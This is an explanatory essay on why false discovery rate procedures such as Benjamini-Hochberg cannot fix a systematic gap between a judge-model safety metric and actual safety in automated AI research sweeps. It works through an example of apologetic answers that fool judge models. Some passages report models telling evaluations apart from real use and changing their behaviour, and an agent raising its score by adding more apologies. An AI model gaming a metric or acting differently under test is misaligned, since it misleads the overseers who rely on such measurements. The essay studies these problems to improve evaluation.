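# Why false discovery control cannot correct a systematic gap between a safety metric and safety

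## Automated sweeps, safety metrics and multiple testing

False discovery rate control is a set of statistical methods for deciding which results to believe after running many tests. Any test can give a good result by luck, so a researcher who runs thousands will get many lucky results. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) introduced the approach, with clinical trials and drug screening among its examples, and geneticists now use it when they search tens of thousands of genes for links to a disease. AI developers now need it too, because software agents can propose and run hundreds of experiments on a model without a person choosing each one. When some of these experiments aim to make the model safer, the agents keep or drop each change according to a number that stands in for safety.

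### How an automated sweep works

In an automated sweep, software or AI agents propose and run a large set of experiments, then rank or filter the results by a score. Each intervention tested, such as a different mix of training data or a new training method, is called a candidate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook on building AI agents, describes a typical cycle. The agent proposes a change, edits the training script, and runs it for a fixed number of minutes so that one bad idea cannot use up the computing budget. It then reads the score, committing the change to the code if the score improved and restoring the previous version if it got worse. Finally, it logs the result and uses the full log to propose the next change.

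Such sweeps already run at some scale. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,197 trials on three training tasks, of which the agents kept 45. No human chose a proposal or repaired a failed trial during the search. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes agents at Meta working on a model that ranks search suggestions. The agents usually wrote seven variants at a time and trained them in parallel. In 31 days they completed 1,097 candidates and accepted 325.

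Two training runs of the same model seldom get exactly the same score, so the Meta team used repeat runs to measure the usual difference. The system accepted a candidate only if it beat a repeat run from the same round by at least that much.

### Why safety research scores a stand-in

Meta could also check its final model against the result it wanted. For over a week, the company served the new ranker to one group of users and the old one to another, and the new ranker raised the number of searches by 0.23%. An earlier version of the agents had optimized a different laboratory score, which the engineers replaced when it turned out not to track what users did.

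Safety researchers often have no such check. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody can safely put an advanced model where it could do serious harm and watch whether it does. Developers working on capabilities can usually measure an ability directly, adjust the training and measure again. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, has to rely on proxies such as honesty tests, attempts by human testers to provoke bad behaviour, and experiments on weaker and safer models. Someone must then judge how far the results apply to the deployed model. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to optimise against such proxies early in the automation of alignment research, and Anthropic has already run automated researchers that do so.

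Making the test resemble deployment has limited benefit. Some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour in response, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release on an international scientific review.

The safety property is what the developer cares about, such as how rarely the deployed model causes harm. The sweep instead measures a safety metric, commonly the share of responses that a judge model flags as harmful. A judge model is a second AI system that grades the first one's answers. Developers' public claims also rest on metrics. When OpenAI described its model GPT-6 Astra in 2026 as significantly safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in higher-risk scenarios, it cited the two models' responses to a collection of difficult requests, some from real use and some from testers trying to make the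 model fail.

### How luck produces improvements

Suppose a candidate and the current model answer the same 500 prompts, and the judge model's verdicts on the two differ for 20 of them. On 15 of those, the judge rates the candidate's answer harmless and the current model's harmful. The candidate looks better, but the current model might have done better on another 500 prompts.

A statistician starts by assuming a null hypothesis, which in a sweep is usually that the candidate is no better than the current model. If that is true, each disagreement favours the candidate with a probability of at most one half, like the toss of a fair coin. Twenty tosses give 15 or more heads about 2.1% of the time. The p-value, here 0.021, is the probability of a result at least as favourable as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues,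 2026) uses this coin-toss test to decide whether a self-improving system should adopt a change to itself.

Researchers fix a threshold in advance, commonly 0.05, and reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is no higher than that. A false positive occurs when they reject a null hypothesis that is true. The probability that a candidate is useless also depends on how many candidates in the sweep work, so the p-value alone cannot give that probability. A high p-value does not prove that the null hypothesis is true. In an example from the textbook chapter *Testing*, a simulated coin weighted to land heads 60% of the time came up heads 59 times in 100 tosses. The p-value was 0.089, so a researcher using the 0.05 threshold would have failed to reject the hypothesis that the coin was fair.

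Now suppose an agent tests 1,000 candidates, none of which has any effect on the metric. When the null hypothesis is true, 5% of tests give a p-value at or below 0.05, so the agent should expect 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 candidates to pass. If the tests are independent, the count in a given sweep will usually fall between about 36 and 64. Each candidate that passes has a measured gain and a p-value below the threshold, and nothing in its own results shows that it passed by chance.

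The acceptance rule at Meta was looser than a 0.05 significance threshold. If the noise between training runs follows a bell curve, a useless candidate will beat a repeat run by more than the average difference about one time in five. This rule is reasonable for guiding a search but less reasonable for announcing discoveries, and Li and colleagues ask readers to treat their 325 acceptances as search decisions.

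Picking the best of several candidates makes the problem worse, because the candidate with the highest score is more likely to have been lucky. Sun and colleagues measured how often this misleads a search. They had a small language model propose up to eight changes per round to a program that classifies forest cover, for 200 rounds, and used the same evaluation set throughout. They estimated real performance on 50,000 held-out examples. Depending on the rule for adopting changes, up to 20.7% of the adopted changes were false improvements. Besides selection, some of the error arose because the agent designed later candidates in response to earlier results on the evaluation set, and so began to fit the quirks of that set.

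In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied language models that search other models for patterns of behaviour, such as a tendency to write overlong summaries. Without correction, the methods they tested had false discovery rates of roughly 40% to 95%.

One simple defence is to repeat the experiment. In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), the system reruns its top few candidates with fresh random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of a run. It promotes a candidate only if the gain is still at least twice the baseline's run-to-run variation. But reruns take computing time, and in a large sweep a few useless candidates will do well by chance both times.

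### Two error rates

Multiple-comparison procedures instead tighten the threshold to account for the number of tests. The size of the adjustment depends on which error the researcher wants to limit.

The older target is the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. For *m* independent tests of true null hypotheses at threshold α, it equals 1 − (1 − α)^*m*. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) uses the example of an AI scientist that tries five changes to a program for classifying wines. If all five changes were useless, testing each at 0.05 would produce at least one false positive 23% of the time. With 14 useless changes, the probability exceeds one half, and with 1,000, a false positive is nearly certain.

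The Bonferroni procedure limits this rate by dividing α by the number of tests. In a sweep of 1,000 candidates with α = 0.05, a result counts as significant only if its p-value is at most 0.05/1,000, or 0.00005. This works because the probability of at least one error cannot exceed the sum of the separate error probabilities, which is at most 1,000 × 0.00005, or 0.05.

Such a low threshold also discards many real effects. *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* (2024), a set of notes on statistics, gives the example of brain scanning, where one experiment may test about sixteen thousand small volumes of the brain for activity. Wrongly marking one or two as active does little harm, but a rule strict enough to prevent those errors will miss real but faint activity.

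Benjamini and Hochberg proposed limiting the false discovery rate (FDR) instead. The FDR is the expected share of rejected null hypotheses that are true, counted as zero when the researcher rejects none. If *V* is the number of false positives and *R* is the number of rejections, the FDR is the expected value of *V*/max(*R*, 1).

Suppose an agent sweeps 1,000 candidates, of which 100 really improve the metric, and a test at the 0.05 level detects 80 of those. The test will also pass about 45 of the 900 that do not improve it. The agent will then report about 125 improvements, of which about 36% are false. A developer choosing candidates for closer study might accept 5% or 10% false entries, but 36% would waste a good deal of the follow-up work.

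### The two procedures on ten p-values

Take a small sweep of ten candidates, A to J, with these p-values:

A 0.210, B 0.004, C 0.041, D 0.740, E 0.001, F 0.024, G 0.060, H 0.012, I 0.480, J 0.023.

With no correction and a threshold of 0.05, six candidates pass: B, C, E, F, H and J.

Bonferroni at α = 0.05 lowers the threshold to 0.05/10 = 0.005. Only E and B pass.

The Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure needs a target FDR, *q*, here also 0.05. It has three steps:

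1. Sort the *m* p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the *k*-th smallest with *kq*/*m*. With ten tests and *q* = 0.05, the limit is 0.005 for the smallest p-value, 0.010 for the next, and so on up to 0.050.
3. Find the last p-value in the list that is within its limit. Reject the null hypothesis for that candidate and for every candidate above it.

| Rank *k* | Candidate | p-value | Limit *kq*/*m* | Within limit? |
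|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E | 0.001 | 0.005 | yes |
| 2 | B | 0.004 | 0.010 | yes |
| 3 | H | 0.012 | 0.015 | yes |
| 4 | J | 0.023 | 0.020 | no |
| 5 | F | 0.024 | 0.025 | yes |
| 6 | C | 0.041 | 0.030 | no |
| 7 | G | 0.060 | 0.035 | no |
| 8 | A | 0.210 | 0.040 | no |
| 9 | I | 0.480 | 0.045 | no |
| 10 | D | 0.740 | 0.050 | no |

The last p-value within its limit is F's, at rank 5, so BH selects E, B, H, J and F. J is included even though its p-value is over the limit for rank 4, because BH picks the longest list for which a rough estimate of the proportion of false positives stays within *q*. Ten tests at a threshold of 0.024 would produce at most 10 × 0.024 = 0.24 false positives on average, which is 4.8% of five selections, just under the target. Stopping at J would give 0.23 over four selections, or about 5.8%, and going on to C would give 0.41 over six, or about 6.8%. Benjamini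 and Hochberg proved that, for independent tests, the procedure keeps the FDR at or below *q*.

The choice of procedure can change what a study may claim. Benjamini and Hochberg applied both the Bonferroni correction and their own procedure (BH) to 15 comparisons from a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart attack patients. Three differences were significant under Bonferroni, and BH added a fourth, the reduction in deaths.

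AI-run experiments show a similar trade-off. When Madras and colleagues added a procedure related to BH to the language-model searches, false discovery rates fell to around their 10% target, but the number of true discoveries also fell by 36% on average for the same number of queries.

Suppose, though, that a judge model tends to overlook harmful answers when they are worded politely, and that a candidate mainly makes the model being tested more polite. Its score would improve on the first set of prompts, on a fresh set, and on a set a hundred times larger. Bonferroni and BH limit false positives caused by chance, so they cannot correct a metric that is wrong in the same way every time.

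## The three parts of a measured improvement

Suppose a candidate adds many apologetic answers to a model's training data. The retrained model opens more of its replies with "I'm sorry" and then gives the same content as before. The judge model flags 3 percentage points fewer answers as harmful, although a careful human reader would find just as many harmful answers as before.

Real judge models make this mistake. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) added an apology to the start of answers to safety-related prompts and left the rest unchanged. In one example, the answer apologised for being unable to respond and then supplied tweets claiming that chemtrails are real. Eleven judge models then had to say which version was safer, or that the two were equally safe. The right verdict was always a tie, but nine judges favoured the apology, and the most susceptible did so almost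 every time. Of the other two, one favoured the original and one called nearly every pair a tie. These judges were models from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may react differently.

### Defining the parts

The measured improvement of a candidate is the sum of three parts:

*D* = *T* + *B* + *e*

The true improvement, *T*, is the candidate's effect on the safety property. On the metric's scale, *T* is the fall in the share of answers that a judge who never errs would flag if it read every answer the deployed model gives. In the apology case, *T* is zero.

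The systematic divergence, *B*, is the part of the candidate's effect on the metric that is not an effect on safety and does not shrink with more data. In the apology case it is 3 points.

The sampling noise, *e*, is the part that would differ if the developer repeated the measurement. A repeat uses new prompts from the same source and new random seeds for training and judging, but keeps the same judge model and instructions. If one measurement of the apologetic candidate gives an improvement of 4.2 points, *e* is 1.2. If a repeat gives 1.8 points, *e* is −1.2.

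With unlimited data, the noise *e* would average out, leaving the metric effect, *T* + *B*. The equation holds for every candidate by definition, because *e* is the measured improvement minus the metric effect, and *B* is the metric effect minus the true improvement. The size of each part in a given sweep is an empirical question.

Other sciences divide error the same way. IUPAC, the chemistry union, defines *systematic error* in its dictionary of terms as the mean of infinitely many measurements minus the true value, which corresponds to *B*. It defines *random error* as one result minus the same mean, which corresponds to *e*. The JCGM, an international committee that maintains the vocabulary of measurement, notes that a systematic error may have an unknown cause and may vary, but only predictably. It defines random error as varying unpredictably from one replicate to the next.

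The closest match to the full equation comes from research on drug and vaccine safety. In *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023) treat an estimated effect as the sum of the true effect, systematic error and sampling error. They simulated patients for whom an exposure had no effect on an outcome, but a third variable slightly raised the chance of both. As the number of patients grew, the confidence interval (the range of effects compatible with the data) narrowed around an effect greater than the true one.

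### What happens when the measurement is repeated

Repeating a measurement separates *e* from the metric effect. Suppose that, for the apologetic candidate, the judge changes its verdict from harmful to harmless on 5% of prompts and from harmless to harmful on 2%, for a net gain of 3 points. The change on a single prompt then has a standard deviation of about 26 points. For an average over *n* prompts, the standard deviation of the noise is

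*s* = 26/√*n* points.

Ignoring variation between training runs for the moment, this gives:

| Prompts | *s* (points) | Where *D* falls in about 95% of repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.2 | 0.7 to 5.3 |
| 5,000 | 0.37 | 2.3 to 3.7 |
| 50,000 | 0.12 | 2.8 to 3.2 |

Using a hundred times as many prompts reduces the noise to a tenth, but the 3 points of divergence stay the same in every row. With 50,000 prompts, a developer can be nearly certain that the metric improved even though the model is no safer.

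Each source of noise shrinks only when the developer takes more samples of that source. If the gain also varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, then testing one trained model on 50,000 prompts leaves *s* at about 1 point, because the chance effects of that one run are present in every answer. With *k* training runs, each tested on *n* fresh prompts,

*s*² = σ²(run)/*k* + σ²(prompt)/(*kn*),

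where σ(run) and σ(prompt) are the standard deviations between runs and between prompts. Only more runs can reduce the first term.

Repeats cannot separate *T* from *B*. A candidate that made the model 3 points safer and was scored by a perfect judge could produce the same table. We need information from outside the metric, such as the careful reader's verdicts, to tell the two candidates apart.

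### Reliability and validity

Psychologists have long distinguished a measurement's reliability, which is how consistent it is when repeated, from its validity, which is whether it measures what it is supposed to. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, placed the two on one scale. Both are agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait, with methods as similar as possible for reliability and as different as possible for validity.

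One of their examples used data from 1934 on schoolchildren. Classmates rated each other's courtesy, and the ratings were consistent, with a reliability of 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the ratings had a correlation of only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. They had a much higher correlation, 0.74, with the same classmates' ratings of honesty. Campbell and Fiske read such patterns as signs of method variance, meaning differences in scores that come from the way of measuring. A classmate who likes someone may rate that person as both courteous and honest. (The word-association test was itself unreliable, at 0.28, which accounts for some of the low correlation between methods.)

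The distinction can be written in terms of the decomposition. Suppose *T*, *B* and *e* vary independently across candidates, with standard deviations τ, β and *s*. If the developer measures every candidate twice, the correlation between the two sets of results is the reliability:

(τ² + β²)/(τ² + β² + *s*²).

The correlation between measured and true improvement, one way to put a number on validity, is

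τ/√(τ² + β² + *s*²).

If all three standard deviations are 1 point, the reliability is 0.67 and the correlation with true improvement is 0.58. Unlimited data would reduce *s* to zero and raise the reliability to 1, because divergence is consistent and so counts towards reliability. The correlation with true improvement would rise only to 0.71.

Noise limits a measure's validity. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), on the use of language models in psychology, gives the standard rule that a measure's correlation with any other variable cannot exceed the square root of the measure's reliability. A questionnaire with a reliability of 0.40 can correlate with an outcome at about 0.63 at most, even if the outcome is measured perfectly. Reducing the noise raises this limit, but the actual correlation may remain far below it.

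The term "true score" in test theory can mislead here. The theory's basic equation, *X* = *T* + *E*, splits an observed score into a true score and an error. As Brennan explains in a University of Iowa research report on measurement models, most treatments define the true score as the expected value of the observed score over repeats of the measurement procedure. A true score in this sense corresponds to the metric effect, *T* + *B*, so it includes the judge's bias toward apologies. The course text *Classical Test Theory* notes that a systematic influence can become part of the true score if it persists across repeats.

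Some studies of judge models treat consistency as accuracy. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two judges score the same answers to 29 questions 50 times. It attributes 44.7% of the variance in scores to randomness in the judge and the other 55.3% to differences in quality between the answers. The 44.7% is a fair estimate of noise, but the 55.3% also includes everything else that stayed the same from run to run, including any preference the judges had for length or tone.

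Agreement between different methods can also mislead if the methods share a flaw. Two judge models from different companies may both give apologies higher scores. *Validity and Truth* (Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh, 2003) defines a test as valid for an attribute if and only if its scores measure that attribute. This definition does not mention agreement, so agreement between methods is only evidence of validity, and it is weak evidence when the methods are likely to err together.

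Evidence of that kind is often all a safety researcher can get. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) discusses attributes such as anxiety, for which no single outcome is a fully adequate standard. A researcher then has to combine many imperfect results, including correlations that should be high and others that should be near zero. A safety metric that rises whenever answers become more apologetic fails a check of the second kind, because the two should be nearly uncorrelated.

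### Three forms of divergence

Some divergence shifts every candidate in a sweep by the same amount. This requires something that sets all the candidates apart from the current model. For instance, every candidate might go through an extra round of training that makes answers shorter, while the judge tends to overlook harm in short answers. If this adds 2 points to each candidate's metric effect, their ranking stays the same, but a useless candidate now has a metric effect of 2 points. A judge's general leniency need not cause a shared shift, because *D* compares a candidate with the current model, and leniency that lowers both scores by the same number of points leaves the difference unchanged.

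Leniency can also make *B* negative. If the judge misses 30% of the harmful answers from each model and never flags a harmless one, a true improvement of 10 points appears as 7, and *B* is −3. This error hides part of a real improvement, but it cannot make a candidate that is no safer appear safer.

Other divergence is specific to a candidate. The apologetic candidate gains 3 points from the judge's weakness, while a candidate that leaves the model's tone alone gains nothing. These specific shifts change the ranking, and β measures their spread. Schuemie and colleagues found both shared and specific errors when they estimated a flu vaccine's effect on conditions it could not plausibly cause, such as a bruised toe. When they compared vaccinated people with rates from an earlier period, the errors differed widely between conditions and tended to be positive. The positive average acts as a shared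 shift, and the variation around it is specific to each condition.

Language models' scores contain similar components. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had seven models score the same texts on several qualities. On average, only 34.4% of the variation in scores came from differences between the texts. The rest came from constant differences between models and from particular models departing from their usual pattern on particular texts. The constant differences cancel when a researcher uses one model to compare two texts, but these departures do not.

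*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) treats a benchmark score as a sum of effects from the AI system under test, the test items, the judge and their combinations. One of these effects is a judge's particular reaction to a particular system. Only adding judges, not test items, reduces this effect. The smallest difference between two systems that a test can reliably detect is about 1.96 × √(2σ²), where σ² is the error variance of a system's score. If a judge's reactions to different systems have a standard deviation of 1 point, a developer with one judge and unlimited items still cannot reliably detect a difference smaller than about 2.8 points.

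Adding judges helps only where their biases differ. If nine of eleven judges score apologetic answers higher, averaging their verdicts will keep much of that bias. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tried three panels of judges, and even the best panel remained sensitive to apologies.

The search can also lead to more divergence, because divergence can raise the score. Suppose an agent notices that the apologetic data mix scored well. It proposes a mix with twice as many apologies, then one in which every answer begins with an apology. It can do this without understanding why the score rises or intending to deceive anyone. Scores cannot influence the specific shifts in a list of candidates fixed in advance. But when proposals depend on earlier scores, later candidates can have larger shifts than earlier ones, so measurements from the early rounds may understate the divergence at the end.

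*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this kind of divergence in research on attacks, which search for responses that a judge labels harmful. One attack, Best-of-N, can generate up to 10,000 responses to a request and keep the one the judge rates most likely to be harmful. With so many attempts, it is likely to find harmless responses that the judge wrongly flags. Another attack uses the judge's scores directly in its optimisation. Human labels showed that many attacks owed part of their reported success to harmless responses wrongly flagged by the judge. In a safety sweep, the opposite mistake, passing a harmful answer, improves the measured result.

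### Borderline cases

Whether a cause of error belongs to *B* or to *e* sometimes depends on what the developer claims. Take a benchmark with a fixed set of 500 prompts. If the claim concerns only those prompts, their selection causes no error. If the claim concerns a larger collection of which the 500 are a random sample, their selection is a source of noise, since another sample would give a somewhat different result. Rerunning the same 500 prompts will not reveal this noise, because the selection affects every run in the same way, and the developer may mistake it for a stable effect.

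If the prompts come from the wrong collection, the error is divergence. Suppose a candidate reduces harmful answers by 4 points on prompts about hacking and has no effect on prompts about self-harm. The benchmark is split evenly between the two topics, so the metric improves by 2 points even with a perfect judge. If hacking makes up a tenth of the relevant prompts in deployment, the true improvement is 0.4 points and the other 1.6 are divergence. Drawing fresh prompts in the same mix would not reduce the divergence. A test has what Cronbach and Meehl call content validity only if its items are a sample of the universe that interests the investigator. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies the same requirement to language-model benchmarks.

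Test designers make this choice explicitly. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats individual writing tasks and raters as random samples because its conclusions are meant to extend to other tasks and raters, but it treats the two task types as fixed because every version of the exam contains both.

A judge's variation from run to run is noise, while a consistent preference for a style causes divergence whenever a candidate changes that style without changing the harm. One judge can have both. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that three of their judges, including GPT-4 Turbo, changed by 3.1% to 5.7% between runs, even at the setting meant to make their output repeatable. Averaging several runs would reduce that variation but would not affect GPT-4 Turbo's preference for apologies, which was the strongest of any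 judge tested.

The same preference for apologies may do little harm in ordinary use. Models often apologise when they refuse a dangerous request, so a judge that relies on apologies may often be right. The error appears when a candidate adds apologies without adding refusals. So *B* depends on both the judge and the candidate, and a judge that was accurate on earlier models may not be accurate on a new candidate.

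The wording of the judge's instructions can cause either systematic divergence or noise. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that rerunning a judge with one set of instructions measures only the randomness in its output, because the phrasing stays the same. A sweep that uses one phrasing throughout keeps whatever divergence that phrasing causes. If each repeat used a new phrasing with the same meaning, the effect would become noise and average out. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Variation from items, equivalent prompts and reruns shrinks with averaging within one design, but the effect of the chosen model or scoring method shrinks only when researchers average across designs.

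Overfitting to test items, which contributed to the false improvements that Sun and colleagues counted, belongs to *e*. Suppose an agent has worked with the same 500 prompts for so long that its candidates refuse those requests and few others. The gain will mostly disappear on fresh prompts, which makes it noise by definition. But unlike with ordinary noise, the expected value of *e* is no longer zero, and the formula for *s* no longer applies because it assumes that the sample and the candidate are independent. In *Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives*, Lazic (2021) argues more generally that researchers cannot control false positives if they derive and test a hypothesis on the same data. Many groups working on the same data can have this problem collectively. Lazic counts more than 2,000 publications based on one collection of Alzheimer's data.

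If the agent has overfitted to the judge, for example by learning that apologies raise its score, the gain will also appear on fresh prompts, and it belongs to *B*. Testing on fresh prompts with the same judge therefore reveals overfitting to the prompts but not to the judge.

The developer's purpose can determine whether an effect is an error. Campbell and Fiske observe that a response habit one tester wants to exclude may be the trait another wants to measure. The extra apologies count as divergence only because the safety property concerns harm, and they could be a true improvement for a company that wants a more courteous chatbot.

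The hardest case is a property with no natural scale. *A Coin Flip for Safety* has people grade responses from 1, a clear refusal, to 5, full compliance with a harmful request, and counts grades of 3 and above as harmful. The grades put responses in order, but the step from 2 to 3 need not be the same size as the step from 4 to 5. Suppose a candidate moves 5% of answers from grade 3 to grade 2 and 2% from grade 4 to grade 5. The share counted as harmful falls by 5 percentage points, but the model is less safe if moving an answer from 4 to 5 adds more than 2.5 times the harm that moving one from 3 to 2 removes.

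If people can agree only on whether a model became safer, less safe or neither, the sign of *T* is meaningful but not its size. Statements about the sizes of *B*, τ and β then depend on the chosen scale. The apologetic candidate is still no safer on any scale, because its answers are exactly as harmful as before.

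## What a controlled false discovery rate certifies

A large sweep may contain hundreds of candidates like the apologetic one, which improve the metric but leave safety unchanged. If a developer applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) to that sweep, most of these candidates will be listed as discoveries. The procedure will still have worked as intended, because its theorem limits only the expected share of discoveries that don't actually improve the metric.

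### The theorem

For independent tests, Benjamini and Hochberg proved a slightly stronger bound than *q* itself. If *m*₀ of the *m* null hypotheses are true, BH keeps

FDR ≤ *q* · *m*₀/*m*.

For example, if 900 of 1,000 candidates have no effect on the metric, BH at *q* = 0.05 has an FDR of at most 4.5%. The bound holds regardless of how large the other 100 effects are.

Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*, gave a shorter proof, which also shows how the procedure works. Suppose BH returns a list of *k* candidates. Its cut-off is then *kq*/*m*, and a useless candidate gets a p-value that low with a probability of at most *kq*/*m*. If it does, it makes up 1/*k* of the list. On average it therefore adds at most

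(*kq*/*m*) × (1/*k*) = *q*/*m*

to the false share. The length of the list cancels out, so a longer list admits useless candidates more easily but gives each of them less weight. Adding up the *m*₀ useless candidates gives *q* · *m*₀/*m*. Independence matters because the other candidates' p-values determine how long the list will be if this candidate joins it, and the proof needs those p-values to be unrelated to the candidate's own luck.

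### What the theorem assumes

The p-values must be valid. *False discovery rate control with compound p-values* (Barber and Samworth, 2025) defines this to mean that when a null hypothesis is true, the probability of a p-value at or below *t* is no more than *t*, for every *t* from 0 to 1. A developer can break this condition by leaving out a source of noise. In the earlier figures, testing on 5,000 prompts leaves noise of 0.37 points, and a single training run adds noise of 1 point. If the developer calculates p-values from the prompt noise alone, about 28% of useless training recipes will get a p-value of 0.05 or lower, instead of 5%. The same p-values would be valid for the narrower claim that this particular trained copy scores better than the current model.

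Benjamini and Hochberg also assume that the researcher knows the hypotheses in advance. An agent that designs each candidate after seeing earlier scores on the same prompts violates this assumption. The developer can meet it by finalizing the list of candidates and then testing all of them on fresh prompts.

As Barber and Samworth note, the independence requirement is that the p-values of the true null hypotheses are independent of each other and of the other p-values, which can depend on one another in any way. Many sweeps don't meet even this weaker requirement, because the developer compares every candidate with the same current model. If the current model had an unlucky run, all the candidates look better.

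Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that the same bound holds under a form of positive dependence. Roughly, a lucky score for one useless candidate must not make high scores for the others less likely. Formally, let *X* be the full set of test statistics, with higher values meaning stronger evidence of improvement, and let *D* be any set of outcomes that *X* cannot leave when a score rises, such as "at least ten candidates gained 2 points". For each true null hypothesis *i*, the probability that *X* falls in *D*, given *X*ᵢ, must never decrease as *X*ᵢ rises. One-sided comparisons of several treatments with a single control meet this condition when the noise is normally distributed, and a sweep that compares candidates with one current model has the same structure.

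For any other kind of dependence, Benjamini and Yekutieli divide *q* by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*. With 1,000 tests the divisor is about 7.5, so a target of 0.05 becomes 0.0067. They also showed that, for independent one-sided tests, the null hypothesis can include negative effects as well as zero effects, so a developer can test the hypothesis that a candidate does not improve the metric.

In a sweep, *m*₀ is the number of candidates whose metric effect, *T* + *B*, is zero or negative. The true improvement *T* enters the theorem only as part of this sum.

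### A sweep in which nothing improves safety

Suppose none of 1,000 candidates makes the model any safer. The agent has put apologetic answers into the training data of 400 of them, and because the judge overrates such answers, each of these candidates has a metric effect of 3 points. In the decomposition, *T* is zero for every candidate, while *B* is 3 points for these 400 and zero for the other 600, which have no effect on the metric.

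Each comparison uses 5,000 fresh prompts and its own run of the current model, so the tests are independent. If we ignore variation between training runs to keep the arithmetic simple, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.37 points.

A gain of 3 points is about eight times the noise. The 400 apologetic candidates typically get p-values around 10⁻¹⁶, and BH selects all of them. The p-values of the other 600 are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a cut-off of *c* admits about 600*c* of them. The length of the list is therefore

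*k* = 400 + 600*c*.

BH sets the cut-off at *kq*/*m*, which is 0.00005*k* here. Substituting for *k* gives

*c* = 0.02 + 0.03*c*,

so *c* = 0.02/0.97, or about 0.0206. At this cut-off about 12 of the 600 pass by luck (the number would usually fall between about 6 and 20), and the full list has about 412 entries.

Twelve of the 412 discoveries are false about the metric. That is about 3%, which matches the theorem's figure of 0.05 × 600/1,000 = 0.03. All 412 are false about safety.

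The theorem would cover safety only if the p-values were valid for the null hypothesis that a candidate does not improve safety. That hypothesis is true for all 1,000 candidates, so valid p-values would each have at most a 2.06% chance of falling below the cut-off of 0.0206, but for the apologetic candidates the chance is nearly 100%. Barber and Samworth study a looser condition, that the p-values be valid on average. For independent p-values that meet it, BH keeps the FDR at or below 1.93*q*. This sweep does not meet the looser condition either, because it has about 412 p-values below the cut-off and the condition allows an expected number of at most 20.6.

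A stricter correction would remove most of the lucky candidates. The version of BH for arbitrary dependence would admit between one and two of the 600, and Bonferroni would admit any of them in only about 3% of sweeps. Both would still select all 400 apologetic candidates, and no other correction of the same p-values could separate those from real improvements.

### How the artefact loosens the test for other candidates

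The 12 lucky candidates contain no apologies, but they are on the list because of the candidates that do. If the apologies had not moved the metric, all 1,000 null hypotheses would have been true, and BH would have returned an empty list in 95% of sweeps. Finner and Roters (2002), in *Multiple hypotheses testing and expected number of type I. errors*, derived formulas for the expected number of false rejections in this situation. With 1,000 independent tests and *q* = 0.05, the average is about 0.055 per sweep, and the artefact raises it to about 12.

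The increase comes from the way BH picks the longest list whose estimated false share stays within *q*. In symbols, the cut-off *c* must satisfy

*cm*/*r*(*c*) ≤ *q*,

where *r*(*c*) is the number of p-values at or below *c*. At *c* = 0.0206 the numerator is 20.6. With the 400 apologetic candidates on the list, the ratio is 20.6/412, or 5%, and the cut-off is acceptable. With only the 12 others it would be 20.6/12, or about 170%, and BH would have to use a much lower cut-off. The apologetic candidates enlarge the denominator exactly as real safety improvements would.

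A candidate without apologies that had to pass on its own would need a p-value of 0.00005 or less, which means a measured gain of about 1.4 points. Alongside the 400, it needs a gain of only 0.75 points.

The effect depends on how many candidates share the artefact. These figures come from repeating the calculation with other numbers of apologetic candidates:

| Candidates with the artefact | Cut-off | Others admitted by luck | False about the metric | False about safety |
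|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0026 | 2.5 | 4.8% | 100% |
| 100 | 0.0052 | 4.7 | 4.5% | 100% |
| 400 | 0.0206 | 12.4 | 3.0% | 100% |
| 800 | 0.0404 | 8.1 | 1.0% | 100% |

The last row has fewer lucky passes because only 200 candidates lack the artefact, although each of these is more likely to pass. The FDR falls steadily as the artefact spreads. A developer who took a low FDR as a sign of a good sweep would prefer the sweep with 800 apologetic candidates.

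Real effects loosen the cut-off in the same way, as Benjamini and Hochberg intended. If the 400 candidates had made the model safer, finding them would have easily justified a dozen false leads.

Some versions of BH loosen the test further by estimating *m*₀ from the number of high p-values and raising the target to match. In this sweep, such a method would estimate that about 600 null hypotheses are true, raise the working target from 0.05 to 0.05/0.6, or 0.083, and admit about 21 lucky candidates instead of 12. The blog Simply Statistics gives an extreme case using the q-value, roughly the lowest FDR target at which a result would pass. A test with a p-value of 0.8 got a q-value of 0.0001 because nearly all the tests alongside it had tiny p-values. This cannot happen with plain BH, because its p-value cut-off never exceeds *q*.

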